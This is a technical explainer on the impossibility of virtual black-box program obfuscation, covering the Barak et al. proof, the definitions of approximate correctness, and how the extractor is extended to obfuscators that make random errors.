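# Impossibility of approximate and robust program obfuscation

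## What is program obfuscation, and what was proved impossible for exact copies?

Program obfuscation is the rewriting of a computer program so that it behaves the same but its code reveals nothing useful about how it works. An algorithm that does this is called an obfuscator. Software companies use obfuscation to make copying and reverse engineering harder, and programmers hold a contest for the least readable C code. Cryptographers have hoped for more. When Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman first argued that public-key cryptography might be possible, they suggested putting an ordinary encryption program containing a secret key through a "one-way compiler". Anyone could then use the resulting program to encrypt a message, but nobody could extract the key from it. Similarly, someone who had found a fast method of factoring large numbers could sell a program that breaks RSA encryption without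 revealing the method.

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) proved that no obfuscator can rewrite every program so that the new version computes exactly the same function and reveals nothing else, in the natural cryptographic sense. Whether an obfuscator could achieve this secrecy by allowing a few wrong outputs is a separate question, and the answer depends on details of the proof.

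### Basic concepts

The theorem is about circuits. A circuit is a program written as a fixed network of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns a fixed number of input bits into a fixed number of output bits. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of its input (n² or n³, say, but not 2^n), and it may toss coins. A probability is negligible if it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every other inverse polynomial as n grows. For example, 1/2^n is negligible but 1/n^10 is not. An attacker with a negligible chance of success still has only a negligible chance after a polynomial number of tries.

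Oracle access to a program means being able to submit inputs and see the outputs without seeing the code. A customer who uses a program over the internet has this kind of access.

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert, meaning that no efficient algorithm, given the output for a random input, can find an input that produces it, except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate. In private-key encryption, the same secret key encrypts and decrypts, and no efficient algorithm without the key can tell an encryption of 0 from an encryption of 1. A pseudorandom function (PRF) is a keyed function f_K that no efficient algorithm with oracle access can tell from a function with truly random outputs. A one-way function can be used to build a PRF, and a PRF gives a simple encryption scheme. To encrypt a bit b, the sender picks a random string r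 and outputs r together with f_K(r) XOR b. Anyone who has K can recompute f_K(r) and XOR it out to recover b. Without K, f_K(r) looks like a random bit, so b stays hidden.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. That question was still open in December 2026. In a 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that he believes P ≠ NP and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. The cryptographer Nicky Mouha told Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, that if P = NP, almost all cryptography is breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice. The existence of one-way functions is about as mild an assumption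 as cryptography can make, because without them there would not be much cryptography for an obfuscator to serve.

### What an obfuscator has to do

The fullest form of the definition and the proof is in the journal version of the paper, which Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2012) published under the same title. A circuit obfuscator, on their definition, is a probabilistic algorithm O that meets three conditions for every circuit P:

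- Same function: O(P) is a circuit that gives the same output as P on every input. In other words, it is an exact copy.
- Polynomial size: O(P) is at most polynomially larger than P.
- Virtual black-box (VBB) security: for every efficient attacker A that receives O(P) and outputs one bit, there is an efficient simulator S that has only oracle access to P, knows the size of P, and outputs 1 with the same probability as A, up to a negligible difference.

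In symbols, with S^P for the simulator with oracle access to P, |P| for the size of P and μ for a negligible function, the VBB condition is

|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P(|P|) = 1]| ≤ μ(|P|).

The simulator may depend on the attacker, but the same simulator must work for every P. If such a simulator exists, the code does not help the attacker, who could have reached the same conclusion by running the program without seeing its code.

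Without the limit on size, a table of the outputs for all 2^n inputs would count as a perfect but useless obfuscation of any circuit with n input bits, provided the simulator had time in proportion to the table. The table is an exact copy of the circuit and contains nothing except the function itself.

A definition of obfuscation that covered anything the attacker might produce, including long strings and whole programs, would fail for a trivial reason. An attacker who holds O(P) can output O(P), which is a working program for P. If P is a PRF, no simulator with oracle access can write a program that agrees with P even on most inputs. This refutes the definition, but it shows only that someone who has a copy of a program has a copy of it. Barak and colleagues therefore restrict the attacker to a single output bit and let it try to learn only one yes-or-no property of the program, such as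 whether a certain bit of the key is 1. Any obfuscator that satisfied a more ambitious definition would also satisfy this one, so proving that none satisfies this one rules out the others too. They add that an obfuscator this weak would not have been enough for most of the applications people had in mind, which makes the impossibility result stronger.

### Two programs and a secret

The whole proof relies on the fact that someone who has a program's code can give it to another program as input, while someone with only oracle access cannot.

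To exploit it, one needs a function that queries do not give away. If a few well-chosen queries were enough to work out a function completely, the program reconstructed from them would itself be a perfect obfuscation, since it contains only what oracle access had already revealed. So pick two random strings α and β of k bits each, keep them secret, and define two programs:

- C(x) outputs β if x = α, and k zeros for every other x.
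- D(Q), whose input Q is itself the code of a program, outputs 1 if Q(α) = β, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an attacker receives obfuscated versions of C and D. She can run the obfuscated D on the obfuscated C without understanding the code of either. Since obfuscation preserves function, the obfuscated C still maps α to β and the obfuscated D still tests for exactly that, so the output is always 1.

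If we replace C with a program Z that outputs zeros on every input, and the attacker does the same thing, her output is now 0 unless β is all zeros, which has probability 1/2^k. Her one output bit therefore distinguishes the pair (C, D) from (Z, D) almost perfectly.

A simulator with oracle access has to match the attacker's behavior. It can submit strings to C, but it sees only zeros unless it guesses α. It can also submit programs to D, but a program written without knowledge of α and β maps α to β with probability 1/2^k. Submitting the code of C would help, but the simulator does not have it. With k = 128 and a billion queries to each oracle, the chance of seeing a nonzero output is below one in 10^29. The simulator therefore behaves almost identically on (C, D) and on (Z, D), while the attacker's output changes from always 1 to almost always 0. No simulator can match the attacker, so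 no obfuscator is secure for two programs at once.

Barak and colleagues combine the two programs into a single program F, which takes one extra input bit and computes F(0, x) = C(x) and F(1, x) = D(x). Oracle access to F is equivalent to oracle access to C and D. Someone who has the code of F can fix the extra bit to 0 or to 1 to get two separate programs, then run the second on the first as before. For Turing machines, the standard model of programs whose inputs can have any length, this completes the argument once D has a limit on how many steps it runs Q, since otherwise D might wait forever for a program that never stops.

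### Why circuits are harder, and how encryption helps

The argument fails for circuits at the step where the attacker feeds one half of the program, C, into the other half, D. The number of D's input wires is fixed, and the description of the obfuscated C may be too long for them, because obfuscation can make C polynomially larger.

If C and D are obfuscated separately, the designer knows the polynomial that bounds C's growth and can give D enough input wires to hold the obfuscated C's description. This fails when C and D are parts of one circuit. The attacker extracts both halves from the same obfuscated circuit by fixing one bit, so the halves are equally large, and each has more gates than D has input wires. Widening D enlarges the combined circuit and both halves with it, so the description of C's half never fits into D's input.

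What Barak and colleagues do about it is the technical core of the paper. They redesign D so that it never has to take in a whole circuit, but helps the attacker to run one on α a single gate at a time, without showing her α. The new D contains a secret encryption key K and has three functions:

- Given a position i, it outputs an encryption of the i-th bit of α.
- Given two encrypted bits and the name of a logical operation such as AND, it decrypts the bits, applies the operation, and outputs an encryption of the result.
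- Given k encrypted bits, it decrypts them and compares them with β. If they match, it outputs α. Otherwise it outputs zeros.

To test whether Q(α) = β, an attacker who holds a circuit Q first makes k queries to collect encryptions of the bits of α, which are the inputs to Q. She then goes through Q gate by gate. For each gate, she submits the gate's operation and the encrypted values on its incoming wires, and gets back the encrypted value on its outgoing wire. After the last gate she holds encryptions of all the bits of Q(α), which she submits for comparison with β. If Q(α) = β, she receives α. A circuit with a million gates requires about a million queries, but the size of Q is no longer a problem because each query is short, with a length that depends on k and not on Q's size.

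Encryption uses fresh random bits, but a circuit always gives the same output on the same input. D therefore applies a PRF with a second secret key to each query and uses the result as the random bits for that encryption.

All this generosity on the part of D would be a mistake if it also helped someone with mere oracle access, since the simulator can run the same gate-by-gate procedure on any circuit it likes. But it would need a circuit that maps α to β. The only one around is C, and the simulator cannot see the gates of C. It could also try to squeeze α out of the encrypted bits directly. The proof that this is hopeless replaces the real D, in steps too small for any efficient algorithm to notice, with a D that knows nothing about α:

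1. Put truly random bits in place of the PRF that supplies the randomness for encryption. By the definition of a PRF, no efficient algorithm sees a difference.
2. Let the comparison with β always fail. Nothing else in D depends on β, so the simulator's chance of ever submitting encryptions of exactly those k bits is negligible anyway.
3. Let every gate query return an encryption of 0 whatever the right result is, changing one query at a time. If an algorithm noticed any one of these changes, it could tell an encryption of 0 from an encryption of 1.
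4. Replace the encrypted bits of α with encryptions of zeros, again one at a time.

After the last step, the answers contain no information about α, so the simulator can only guess. Step 3 needs an encryption scheme that stays secure even if the attacker could have ciphertexts of her choice decrypted beforehand, because someone imitating D has to decrypt the earlier queries to answer them. The simple PRF scheme has this property, so the construction requires only one-way functions.

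### The theorem

With the new D, an attacker can split an obfuscated glued circuit into its two halves and run the C half gate by gate with the help of the D half, which gives her a string. She then feeds that string into the C half and answers 1 if the output is anything but zeros. If the circuit was made from C and D, she answers 1 unless β is all zeros, so with probability 1 − 1/2^k. If it was made from Z and D, she never answers 1. With only oracle access, the two cases look the same up to a negligible difference. Therefore, if one-way functions exist, circuit obfuscators with VBB security do not exist.

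Besides showing that the definition fails, the proof constructs an unobfuscatable function family, a set of keyed functions whose key stays hidden under oracle access but is easy to compute from any exact copy. In the 2001 version by Barak and colleagues, the secret was a single bit indicating whether the circuit was built from C or from Z. With oracle access, nobody can guess that bit noticeably better than by tossing a coin.

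The journal version shows how to recover the full source code from any exact copy. Barak and colleagues add a third part to the circuit, which outputs the complete description of D and a further random string γ on input α, and zeros on any other input. An efficient algorithm, the extractor, obtains α from the copy by the gate-by-gate procedure. It then feeds α to the C part to get β, and to the third part to get D and γ. With α, β, D and γ, it has everything needed to reconstruct the original. This takes roughly the square of the copy's running time. An algorithm with only oracle access cannot distinguish γ from a fresh random string, even when it is given a candidate for γ to check.

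The extractor works on every exact copy of polynomial size, even one found by searching all possible circuits, with unlimited time, for the most confusing one. The result still holds for an obfuscator that only has to handle this one family, may fail on all but a non-negligible fraction of its members, and only has to hide one property from one attacker, both fixed in advance.

Barak and colleagues prove that efficient obfuscators do not exist, without assuming that one-way functions do. Suppose that an efficient obfuscator O exists. Take the tiny circuit that outputs a bit b on a secret random input α and 0 everywhere else. With oracle access, nobody can guess b noticeably better than by a coin toss, because finding α is infeasible. By VBB security, nobody can guess it from the obfuscated circuit either, even though that circuit determines b because it still computes the same function. Now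 consider the map from α, b and the obfuscator's coin tosses to the obfuscated circuit. It is easy to compute because O is efficient, but anyone who could invert it would learn b, so it is a one-way function. Since the existence of one-way functions rules out obfuscators, O cannot exist. This argument does not extend to obfuscators with unlimited time, because the map would no longer be easy to compute. For those, the theorem still assumes that one-way functions exist.

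The theorem rules out a method that obfuscates every program, but leaves open whether some particular useful program can be obfuscated. C and D are contrived, as their inventors acknowledge. In a non-technical essay about the confusion the paper had caused, Barak tries out a plain-language definition, under which a compiler is an obfuscator if, for every program that is hard to learn from its input-output behaviour, a hacker cannot reconstruct the source code from the obfuscated version. No compiler can meet even this seemingly minimal definition, because the programs in the family built from C and D are hard to learn in this way, yet their source code can be fully reconstructed from any obfuscated version.

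The theorem doesn't rule out commercial obfuscators that make no precise security claim, because there is no claim to refute. Barak does not count this in their favour. He describes their history as a cycle in which someone builds an obfuscator, an industry adopts it, an attacker breaks it, and someone builds another. His way out is a new definition of obfuscation that is weak enough to avoid the counterexample but strong enough to be useful. One attempt is indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which requires only that obfuscations of two equivalent programs of equal size look alike.

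The other way around the impossibility result is to allow an inexact copy, and the 2001 construction is vulnerable to this. The extractor's queries to D depend on the gates of the C part it is running. As Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) point out in a manuscript of the same paper, an obfuscator that is allowed to make errors could choose the C part at random from a huge number of equivalent circuits, find a query to D that only this choice produces, and make D answer it wrongly.

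## What can it mean for a program to be approximately the same?

Cryptographers have used several definitions of "approximately", and the choice determines whether a program that answers a single query wrongly still counts as the same program. Under some definitions, the inputs that produce errors must vary from one obfuscation to the next, while under others they may stay the same. Some definitions forbid wrong answers and only allow the program to leave a query unanswered.

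### A signature checker that rejects everything

Running two programs on random inputs and counting how often their outputs match can miss the inputs that matter, as Barak and colleagues show with signature verification. In a digital signature scheme, the owner of a secret key signs messages, and a verification program V takes a message and a signature and outputs 1 if the signature is valid and 0 if it is not. Suppose each message has exactly one valid signature, 256 bits long. A random signature on a random message is then valid with probability 1/2^256. A program that always outputs 0 disagrees with V only on valid signatures, so no realistic number of random tests will tell the two apart. This program hides the workings of V perfectly, because it contains nothing of V, but it is useless because it rejects every valid signature.

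Choosing the test inputs more cleverly does not help, because an efficient algorithm that found inputs V accepts without knowing the signing key would be forging signatures, which is impossible in a secure scheme. The program that always rejects therefore agrees with V on all but a negligible share of inputs under every distribution that one can sample efficiently without the key. Signed messages would distinguish the two programs, but only the owner of the key can produce them.

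The all-zero program Z from the two-program proof is an approximation of the same kind. It differs from C on only one of the 2^k inputs, α, but that is the only input on which C outputs anything other than zero.

### Random errors

Barak and colleagues want a definition under which the obfuscated program can take the place of the original in any application. They therefore require it to be reliable on each input separately. Let P be the original program and P′ the obfuscated one, which varies with the obfuscator's coin tosses. The obfuscator has random error at most ε if

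for every input x: Pr[P′(x) ≠ P(x)] ≤ ε, over the obfuscator's coin tosses.

For any input x chosen before the obfuscator tosses its coins, the resulting program must be right on x with probability at least 1 − ε. The signature checker that rejects everything fails this test, because if x is a message with its genuine signature, the checker is wrong on x with probability 1.

An obfuscator can have a small chance of error on each input even if every program it produces contains errors. For example, it could pick a random seven-bit string for each program and make the program give wrong answers on all inputs that begin with that string. Every program would then be wrong on one input in 128, but any particular input would have a 1 in 128 chance of being affected, so the random error would be below 1%.

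Volkovich (2021), in *The Final Nail in the Coffin of Statistically-Secure Obfuscator*, uses a stricter definition, stated for indistinguishability obfuscation. With probability at least 1 − ε over the coin tosses, the obfuscated program must be correct on all inputs at once. An obfuscator that satisfies this also has random error at most ε, because a program that is wrong on x cannot be an exact copy. The converse is false because the seven-bit obfuscator never produces an exact copy.

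Random errors are also easy to reduce. Suppose an obfuscated program has a 1% chance of being wrong on any given input. The obfuscator can run three times with fresh randomness and combine the results into one program that takes a majority vote. The vote is wrong on a given input only if at least two of the three parts are wrong, and the chance of that is about 0.03%.

### Fixed errors

For many purposes it is enough that a program works on most of the inputs it will meet. Canetti, Kalai and Paneth (2015), in *On Obfuscation with Random Oracles*, define approximation in this way. They fix a distribution on the inputs, such as the uniform one, and require

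Pr[P′(x) ≠ P(x)] ≤ ε, over a random input x and the obfuscator's coin tosses.

This requirement allows the errors to fall on the same inputs every time. For example, an obfuscator whose programs are always wrong on inputs beginning with seven zeros meets it with ε = 1/128 under the uniform distribution. A majority vote over several obfuscated copies cannot correct these errors, because all the copies are wrong on the same inputs. The answer on the all-zero input is always wrong, so the obfuscator has a random error of 100% by the definition of Barak and colleagues. A small fixed error therefore does not imply a small random error.

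The formula averages over inputs and coin tosses together, so some obfuscated programs can be much worse than others. An attacker holds only one of them, so it matters how many are reasonably good. For errors close to one half, Canetti and colleagues show that if the average error is at most 1/2 − ε, then with probability at least ε/2 the obfuscated program agrees with the original on at least a share (1 + ε)/2 of the inputs. For example, if the average agreement is 52%, then ε = 2%, and at least 1% of the obfuscated programs agree with the original on at least 51% of inputs. If fewer did, the average could not reach 52%, because even with 1% of the programs perfect and the rest at 51%, it would be only about 51.5%. An extractor that works on every program with at least 51% agreement would therefore succeed against at least one obfuscation in a hundred, which is far too often for a secure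 obfuscator.

Later work on weaker kinds of obfuscation measures errors in much the same way. In *On the Complexity of Compressing Obfuscation*, Asharov, Ephraim and colleagues also take the probability over the inputs and the obfuscation together. Bitansky and Vaikuntanathan (2015) require agreement on slightly more than half of the inputs under a particular distribution that can be sampled efficiently.

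### From random errors to fixed errors and back

A small random error implies a small fixed error. If the obfuscated program is wrong on each input with probability at most ε, then it is wrong with probability at most ε on an input drawn from any distribution. This also bounds the errors of individual programs. Let e be the share of inputs on which a particular obfuscated program is wrong. The average of e over the coin tosses is at most ε. If e were above √ε with probability more than √ε, this average would exceed √ε · √ε = ε. So, as Barak and colleagues note, with probability at least 1 − √ε the obfuscated program agrees with the original on at least a share 1 − √ε of the inputs.

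For ε = 1%, √ε is 10%, so at least 90% of the obfuscated programs are right on at least 90% of the inputs. Similarly, at most 2% of the programs can be wrong on half or more of the inputs, because 2% of 50% is already the permitted average error of 1%. Although √ε is larger than ε, it is still negligible if ε is.

Allowing fixed errors is a weaker requirement than allowing only random ones, so proving it impossible to meet is a stronger result. Barak and colleagues proved impossibility for random errors, but left open whether an obfuscator could succeed if it only had to be right on most inputs from a particular distribution. Bitansky and Paneth (2013), in *On the impossibility of approximate obfuscation and applications to resettable cryptography*, ruled this out too, assuming that trapdoor permutations (one-way permutations that become easy to invert with a secret) exist.

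For some functions, the obfuscator can turn fixed errors back into random ones. Suppose P computes the XOR of a secret selection of its input bits, so that P(x XOR r) = P(x) XOR P(r) for all x and r. Suppose also that P′ is wrong on a fixed 1% of inputs. The obfuscator can pick a random string r, build it into the program, and have the program answer P′(x XOR r) XOR P′(r) in place of P′(x). Whatever x is, both x XOR r and r are uniformly random, so each evaluation is wrong with probability 1%, and the new program is wrong on x with probability at most 2%.

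A function is random self-reducible if its value on a chosen input can be computed from its values on inputs that look random. Asharov and colleagues point out that earlier methods for correcting the errors of approximate indistinguishability obfuscators include a step that computes values this way. The functions in the original impossibility proof lack this property because C almost always outputs zeros on random inputs, and these outputs contain no information about its value on α.

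### Programs that may refuse to answer

Bitansky and Paneth also consider an obfuscated program that never gives a wrong answer but may output a stop symbol, written ⊥, in place of the right one. In symbols, with δ for the share of inputs on which the program must answer,

P′(x) = P(x) or P′(x) = ⊥ for every x, and Pr[P′(x) ≠ ⊥] ≥ δ over a random input x.

The share δ can be very small, so the program may refuse to answer with probability close to 1. The signature checker that always rejects does not qualify, however small δ is, because 0 is the wrong answer for a genuine signature.

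Such programs come up naturally in cryptographic protocols. In *From the Impossibility of Obfuscation to a New Non-Black-Box Simulation Technique*, Bitansky and Paneth describe a protocol in which one party holds a secret key and evaluates a keyed function on an input that the other party keeps hidden. The key holder must prove at each step that it has followed the rules, so it cannot pass off a wrong value as right, but it can abort the protocol. Because it does not see the input, it cannot choose which inputs to refuse. If it answers on one input with noticeable probability (at least 1 divided by some polynomial), it must answer on every other input with roughly the same probability.

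Running the program repeatedly can overcome refusals of this sort. If each attempt succeeds with probability 1%, independently of the others, the chance that 1,000 attempts all end in refusal is about 1 in 23,000, and the first answer is certain to be right. If the other 99% of attempts gave wrong answers instead, it could be impossible to tell which answer was right. Repetition doesn't help when a program always refuses the same inputs, which the definition allows.

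Replacing every refusal (⊥) with a fixed output, such as all zeros, turns a program that refuses on 10% of inputs into one that is wrong on at most 10%. So for the same share of inputs, allowing an obfuscator to refuse gives it less freedom than allowing it to be wrong. But refusals are tolerable on a larger share of inputs, because they remain manageable even at one half, the point at which wrong answers become unmanageable.

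### Why one half is the natural limit

Suppose two programs P and R give different outputs on every input. For instance, R could be P with its last output bit flipped. A hybrid program H behaves like P on inputs beginning with 0 and like R on inputs beginning with 1, so it agrees with each of them on exactly half of the inputs. Given H, no extractor can determine whether the obfuscator started from P or from R, even with unlimited time, because H approximates both equally well.

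If P and R differ on every input, no program can agree with each of them on more than half of the inputs. The two sets of inputs would overlap, and P and R would give the same output on the overlap. At exactly one half, a program can agree equally well with both, and Bitansky and Paneth give this ambiguity as their reason for stopping there. Their impossibility result covers any agreement noticeably above one half.

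The limit is this low only for functions that disagree almost everywhere. If P and R differ on a share d of the inputs, a hybrid can match both where they agree and split the remaining inputs evenly between them, so that it agrees with each on a share 1 − d/2. Two random functions with one-bit outputs differ on about half of the inputs, so the ambiguity begins at about 75% agreement. Two signature checkers with different keys differ on a negligible share, so the ambiguity begins just short of 100%, where a program that always rejects approximates both. An extractor can therefore recover a family's keys at 51% agreement only if its functions differ from one another on nearly all inputs.

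For functions with a one-bit output, there is an even simpler obstacle to proving impossibility when the obfuscated program only has to be correct with probability 1/2. An obfuscator can ignore the original program, toss a coin, and output a program that always returns the result. For every input, the output is correct with probability exactly 1/2 over the coin toss, and the new program reveals nothing about the original.

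With longer outputs, falling to one half does not make an obfuscated program secure. The code of H might still reveal both P and R, leaving an attacker only two candidates.

The same boundary appears in software watermarking, where a vendor hides a mark in a program and an attacker tries to remove it without ruining the program. Here the attacker chooses the inputs on which the program goes wrong. *Public-Key Watermarking Schemes for Pseudorandom Functions* compares schemes by the share of inputs on which the attacker can change the program's output without removing the mark. The most tolerant schemes allow just under half.

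The limit does not apply to refusal, because half of H's answers are wrong and H is therefore not a legitimate copy of P under that definition. If P and R differ on every input, a single answer other than ⊥ rules one of them out. We can therefore still tell which function a program came from even if it refuses 99% of the time.

| Definition | Who or what sets the error | Can it always hit the same input? | Demand on the obfuscator |
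|---|---|---|---|
| Random error at most ε | The obfuscator's coin tosses, after the choice of x | No, if ε is below 1 | Stronger than fixed error at most ε |
| Fixed error at most ε | The obfuscator, which may choose the inputs in advance | Yes | The weakest of the three for the same ε |
| Refusal on at most a share ε | The obfuscator, which may choose the inputs to refuse but may not give wrong answers | Yes | Stronger than fixed error at most ε, but still meaningful for ε close to 1 |

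## Can an obfuscator escape by making random errors?

One wrong answer is enough to defeat the extractor that recovers the source code from an exact copy. An obfuscator can introduce errors so that any given input has only a negligible chance of producing a wrong answer, yet the extractor always gets one. Barak and colleagues nevertheless announced in 2001 that obfuscators with small random errors are also impossible. Their proof, which they left to the full version of the paper, changes both the extractor and the function D.

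### How to spoil the extractor's run

The extractor for exact copies finds α by running the C part on encrypted bits and querying D for the result of each gate. D always gives the same answer to the same query, and the extractor uses no randomness. The obfuscator can therefore run the extractor on a copy before releasing that copy and record every query the extractor will make.

This is how the obfuscator can carry out the attack that Barak and colleagues describe and cause an error on a query that only its own choice of C part produces.

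For example, the obfuscator could add a chain of 100 gates to the wire that carries the first output bit of C. Each gate takes the previous gate's output as both of its inputs, and a coin toss decides whether the gate is an AND or an OR. Since b AND b and b OR b both equal b, all 2^100 versions of the chain compute the same function. But D computes the random bits for each encryption from the whole query, including the name of the operation, so AND and OR give different encryptions of the same bit. Each ciphertext goes into the next query, so the query for the last gate depends on every earlier choice, and almost no two versions lead to the same final query.

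The obfuscator computes this last query and changes D to answer it with an encryption of the wrong bit, leaving all other answers correct. An input chosen in advance has about a 1 in 2^100 chance of being this query, so the chance of an error on it is negligible. The extractor, however, always makes this query. It therefore gets a wrong first output bit, the comparison with β fails, and D returns zeros instead of α.

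An attacker who noticed the chain could remove it and still find α. But an impossibility proof needs an extractor that works on every approximate copy, including those where the obfuscator's choices are better hidden.

### Queries that reveal almost nothing about the circuit

The attack works because the obfuscator can predict a query. If the extractor's queries did not depend on the gates of the C part, a copy with random error at most ε would answer each query wrongly with probability at most ε, and all m queries correctly with probability at least 1 − mε. Some queries already meet this condition. The extractor always requests the encrypted bits of α at positions 1 to k, and it queries the third part of the circuit, which outputs the description of D, only at α. The gate queries do depend on the gates of the C part, because the extractor must use a circuit's gates to run it.

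Barak and colleagues make these queries almost independent of the circuit. Suppose the extractor could turn any ciphertext into a fresh random encryption of the same bit without learning the bit, and did this to both ciphertexts before each gate query. The query would then depend on the circuit only through the two hidden bits and the operation. A two-bit operation has four truth-table entries, so there are 2^4 = 16 operations and 2 · 2 · 16 = 64 possible cases.

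Within each case, the extractor draws its query at random from a distribution that is the same for every copy, so a copy answers wrongly with probability at most ε, averaged over the obfuscator's coin tosses. But the obfuscator chooses the errors and the C part together, so it can build a C part that leads to whichever of the 64 cases that copy handles worst.

Let e₁, …, e₆₄ be the error rates of one copy in the 64 cases. The largest of them is at most their sum, and each has an average of at most ε over the obfuscator's coin tosses, so

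average of max(e₁, …, e₆₄) ≤ average of (e₁ + … + e₆₄) ≤ 64ε.

Each gate query therefore gets a wrong answer with probability at most 64ε, even if the obfuscator knows which case will come up.

An obfuscator can reach this limit. It picks one of the 64 cases at random, makes D answer every query of that case wrongly, and includes a gate in the C part that produces the case. A gate query fixed in advance belongs to only one case, so it gets a wrong answer with probability 1/64, but the extractor's query for the included gate always gets a wrong answer. With re-encryption, the obfuscator can still affect the run, but an error probability of 1 in 2^100 is no longer enough to spoil it.

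### Who chooses the coins?

The extractor cannot produce fresh encryptions by itself because it lacks the key K. In the simple PRF scheme, encrypting with a new random string s requires f_K(s). So D has to return randomized encryptions. Each gate query needs an additional input r, a random string that the extractor picks anew each time, so that the same two ciphertexts and operation can lead to many different encryptions of the result.

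The simplest design would have D use r directly as the random string for the encryption. As Barak and colleagues point out, this would let someone with mere oracle access control the coins and break the encryption. With the PRF scheme, the attack takes two queries per bit:

1. Ask D for the encrypted first bit of α. The answer is a string s and a bit y, where y = f_K(s) XOR α₁.
2. Ask D for a gate that always outputs 0, which is one of the 16 operations, and submit s as the random string. The answer is s and f_K(s) XOR 0, which is just f_K(s).

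XORing y with f_K(s) gives α₁. With k = 128, 256 queries would reveal all of α, and one query to the third part would then return the description of D with all its keys. Such a family could not be used to prove anything about obfuscation, since oracle access alone would reveal everything.

D could instead apply its PRF, with the second secret key K′, to the whole query, including r, and use the output as the coins. If x stands for the two ciphertexts and the operation, the coins are f_K′(x, r). To someone with oracle access, they look random and independent across queries however she picks r, so the secrecy proof for the original D still works.

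The extractor needs a guarantee that an ordinary PRF does not provide. Pseudorandomness is guaranteed only against parties that do not know the key, but the obfuscator knows K′ because it has the source code. A function could be a PRF and still have a few secret values of x for which it ignores r and always returns the same string. Nobody with only oracle access would find these values, but an obfuscator could steer the extractor's computation towards one and predict the resulting ciphertext.

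### Invoker-randomizable pseudorandom functions

The function that Barak and colleagues use therefore has to satisfy both sides. They call it an invoker-randomizable PRF, where the invoker is whoever submits the query. It takes a q-bit input x and an n-bit input r, returns n bits, and has two properties:

- Without the key K′, no efficient algorithm with oracle access can tell f_K′ from a random function of x and r.
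- For every key K′ and every x, the map from r to f_K′(x, r) is a permutation of the n-bit strings, meaning that each string comes out for exactly one r.

By the second property, a uniformly random r gives coins that are uniformly random for every x, even to someone who knows K′ and has unlimited computing time. An invoker can therefore make the coins random, but she cannot force them to take a value she wants.

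The second property is easy to get alone, but it does not prevent the attack on α. For example, if h is an ordinary PRF, then f_K′(x, r) = h_K′(x) XOR r is a permutation in r for every x. The encryption scheme publishes its coins as the first half of each ciphertext, so after one query the invoker could XOR these coins with her r to get h_K′(x). She could then choose the next r to produce any coins she likes, and the attack would work again with one extra query.

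The construction that works uses a pseudorandom permutation, a keyed function p_S that is a permutation for every key S but looks like a random function to anyone who has only oracle access. Michael Luby and Charles Rackoff had shown in 1988 how to build one from any PRF. Barak and colleagues use a second PRF, g, to choose the key of the permutation:

f_K′(x, r) = p_S(r), where S = g_K′(x).

Each x thus gets its own permutation, and a random r yields random coins by construction. To show that f is also a PRF, Barak and colleagues replace its components one after the other:

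1. Replace g with a truly random function. Each x now has its own random key S. Anyone who noticed the change could tell g from a random function.
2. For each new x that the algorithm submits, replace the permutation p_S with a new random function of r. The algorithm makes only polynomially many queries, so there are only polynomially many replacements, and noticing any one of them would mean telling p_S from a random function.
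3. An independent random function of r for every x is the same thing as one random function of x and r together.

In the second step, a random function can give the same output for two different values of r, which a permutation never does. Such repeats are rare. For n = 128 and a million queries, the chance of seeing one is about 1 in 10^27.

The construction uses only PRFs, so it needs no stronger assumption than the proof for exact copies.

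### Recovering the program from an approximate copy

With the new D, each gate query returns a fresh random encryption of the result. The extractor can pass this straight to the next gate without a separate re-encryption step.

The count of 64 cases assumes that the two ciphertexts in a query are independent, so the extractor has to adjust some gates. If both inputs of a gate come from the same wire, as in the chain of ANDs and ORs, the extractor can take the second input from a different wire and use an operation that ignores that input. It can also add copy gates, which return their first input unchanged, for each encrypted bit of α at the start and for each output bit at the end. All the ciphertexts it combines are then fresh.

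To bound the chance of failure, imagine first that the original D answers every query. The extractor's run is then correct, and each of its queries has the distribution that the argument requires. Now compare the approximate copy with the original on these queries. If the two agree on all of them, the real run is identical to the imagined one and the extractor succeeds. With s gate queries, including those for the copy gates, the chances of a disagreement are:

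- at most ε for each of the k queries that ask for an encrypted bit of α;
- at most 64ε for each of the s gate queries;
- at most ε for the comparison with β, since the extractor submits fresh encryptions of the bits of β whatever the C part looks like;
- at most ε for the C part and at most ε for the third part, both on the input α.

In total, the extractor fails with probability at most (64s + k + 3)ε. If the obfuscator makes programs only polynomially larger, the number of gates is polynomial in k, so the factor in front of ε is a polynomial p(k).

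This gives the theorem of Barak and colleagues. If one-way functions exist, there is a family of circuits whose secrets stay hidden under oracle access, and an efficient extractor that recovers the complete source code from any approximate copy with random error at most ε, with probability at least

1 − ε · p(k).

Such a family is called strongly unobfuscatable. If ε is negligible, ε · p(k) is negligible too, and the extractor almost always succeeds, so an obfuscator with VBB security cannot escape the original impossibility result by making random errors with negligible probability. The extractor now makes its random choices after the obfuscator has produced its copy. The obfuscator can still run the extractor in advance, but the queries in that run will not be the same.

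### How small the error has to be

Suppose k = 128 and the extractor makes a million gate queries. The polynomial then equals 64,000,131, so the bound guarantees something only if ε is below about 1 in 64 million. At ε = 10^−9, the extractor succeeds with probability at least 93.6%, and at ε = 10^−10 with probability at least 99.3%. At ε = 10^−6, the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing.

The C part of an obfuscated program is about as large as the whole program, so the extractor also has to run gates that the obfuscator put there for the encryption in D. That is why the C part has a million gates, when a few hundred are enough to compare a 128-bit input with α and output β. An obfuscator can add more gates to weaken the bound, but only polynomially many.

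The threshold is small at least partly because this extractor fails even when errors are rare. Suppose the obfuscator makes a random 1 in 100,000 of D's answers wrong in each copy and lays out the C part so that every gate affects the output. A run of a million gate queries would then contain about ten errors on average. The chance of having none would be about 1 in 22,000, so the extractor would almost always fail.

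Random errors protect a program less when several obfuscated copies of it are available. Suppose the obfuscator makes three such copies with independent coin tosses, perhaps for three customers who then pool them. A majority vote of the copies is wrong on a given input with probability about 3 in 10 billion. The combined program has about three million gates, and the extractor fails with probability at most 192 million times this number, or about 6%. If each copy has a random error of 1%, the same calculation gives a success rate above 98% with 13 copies.

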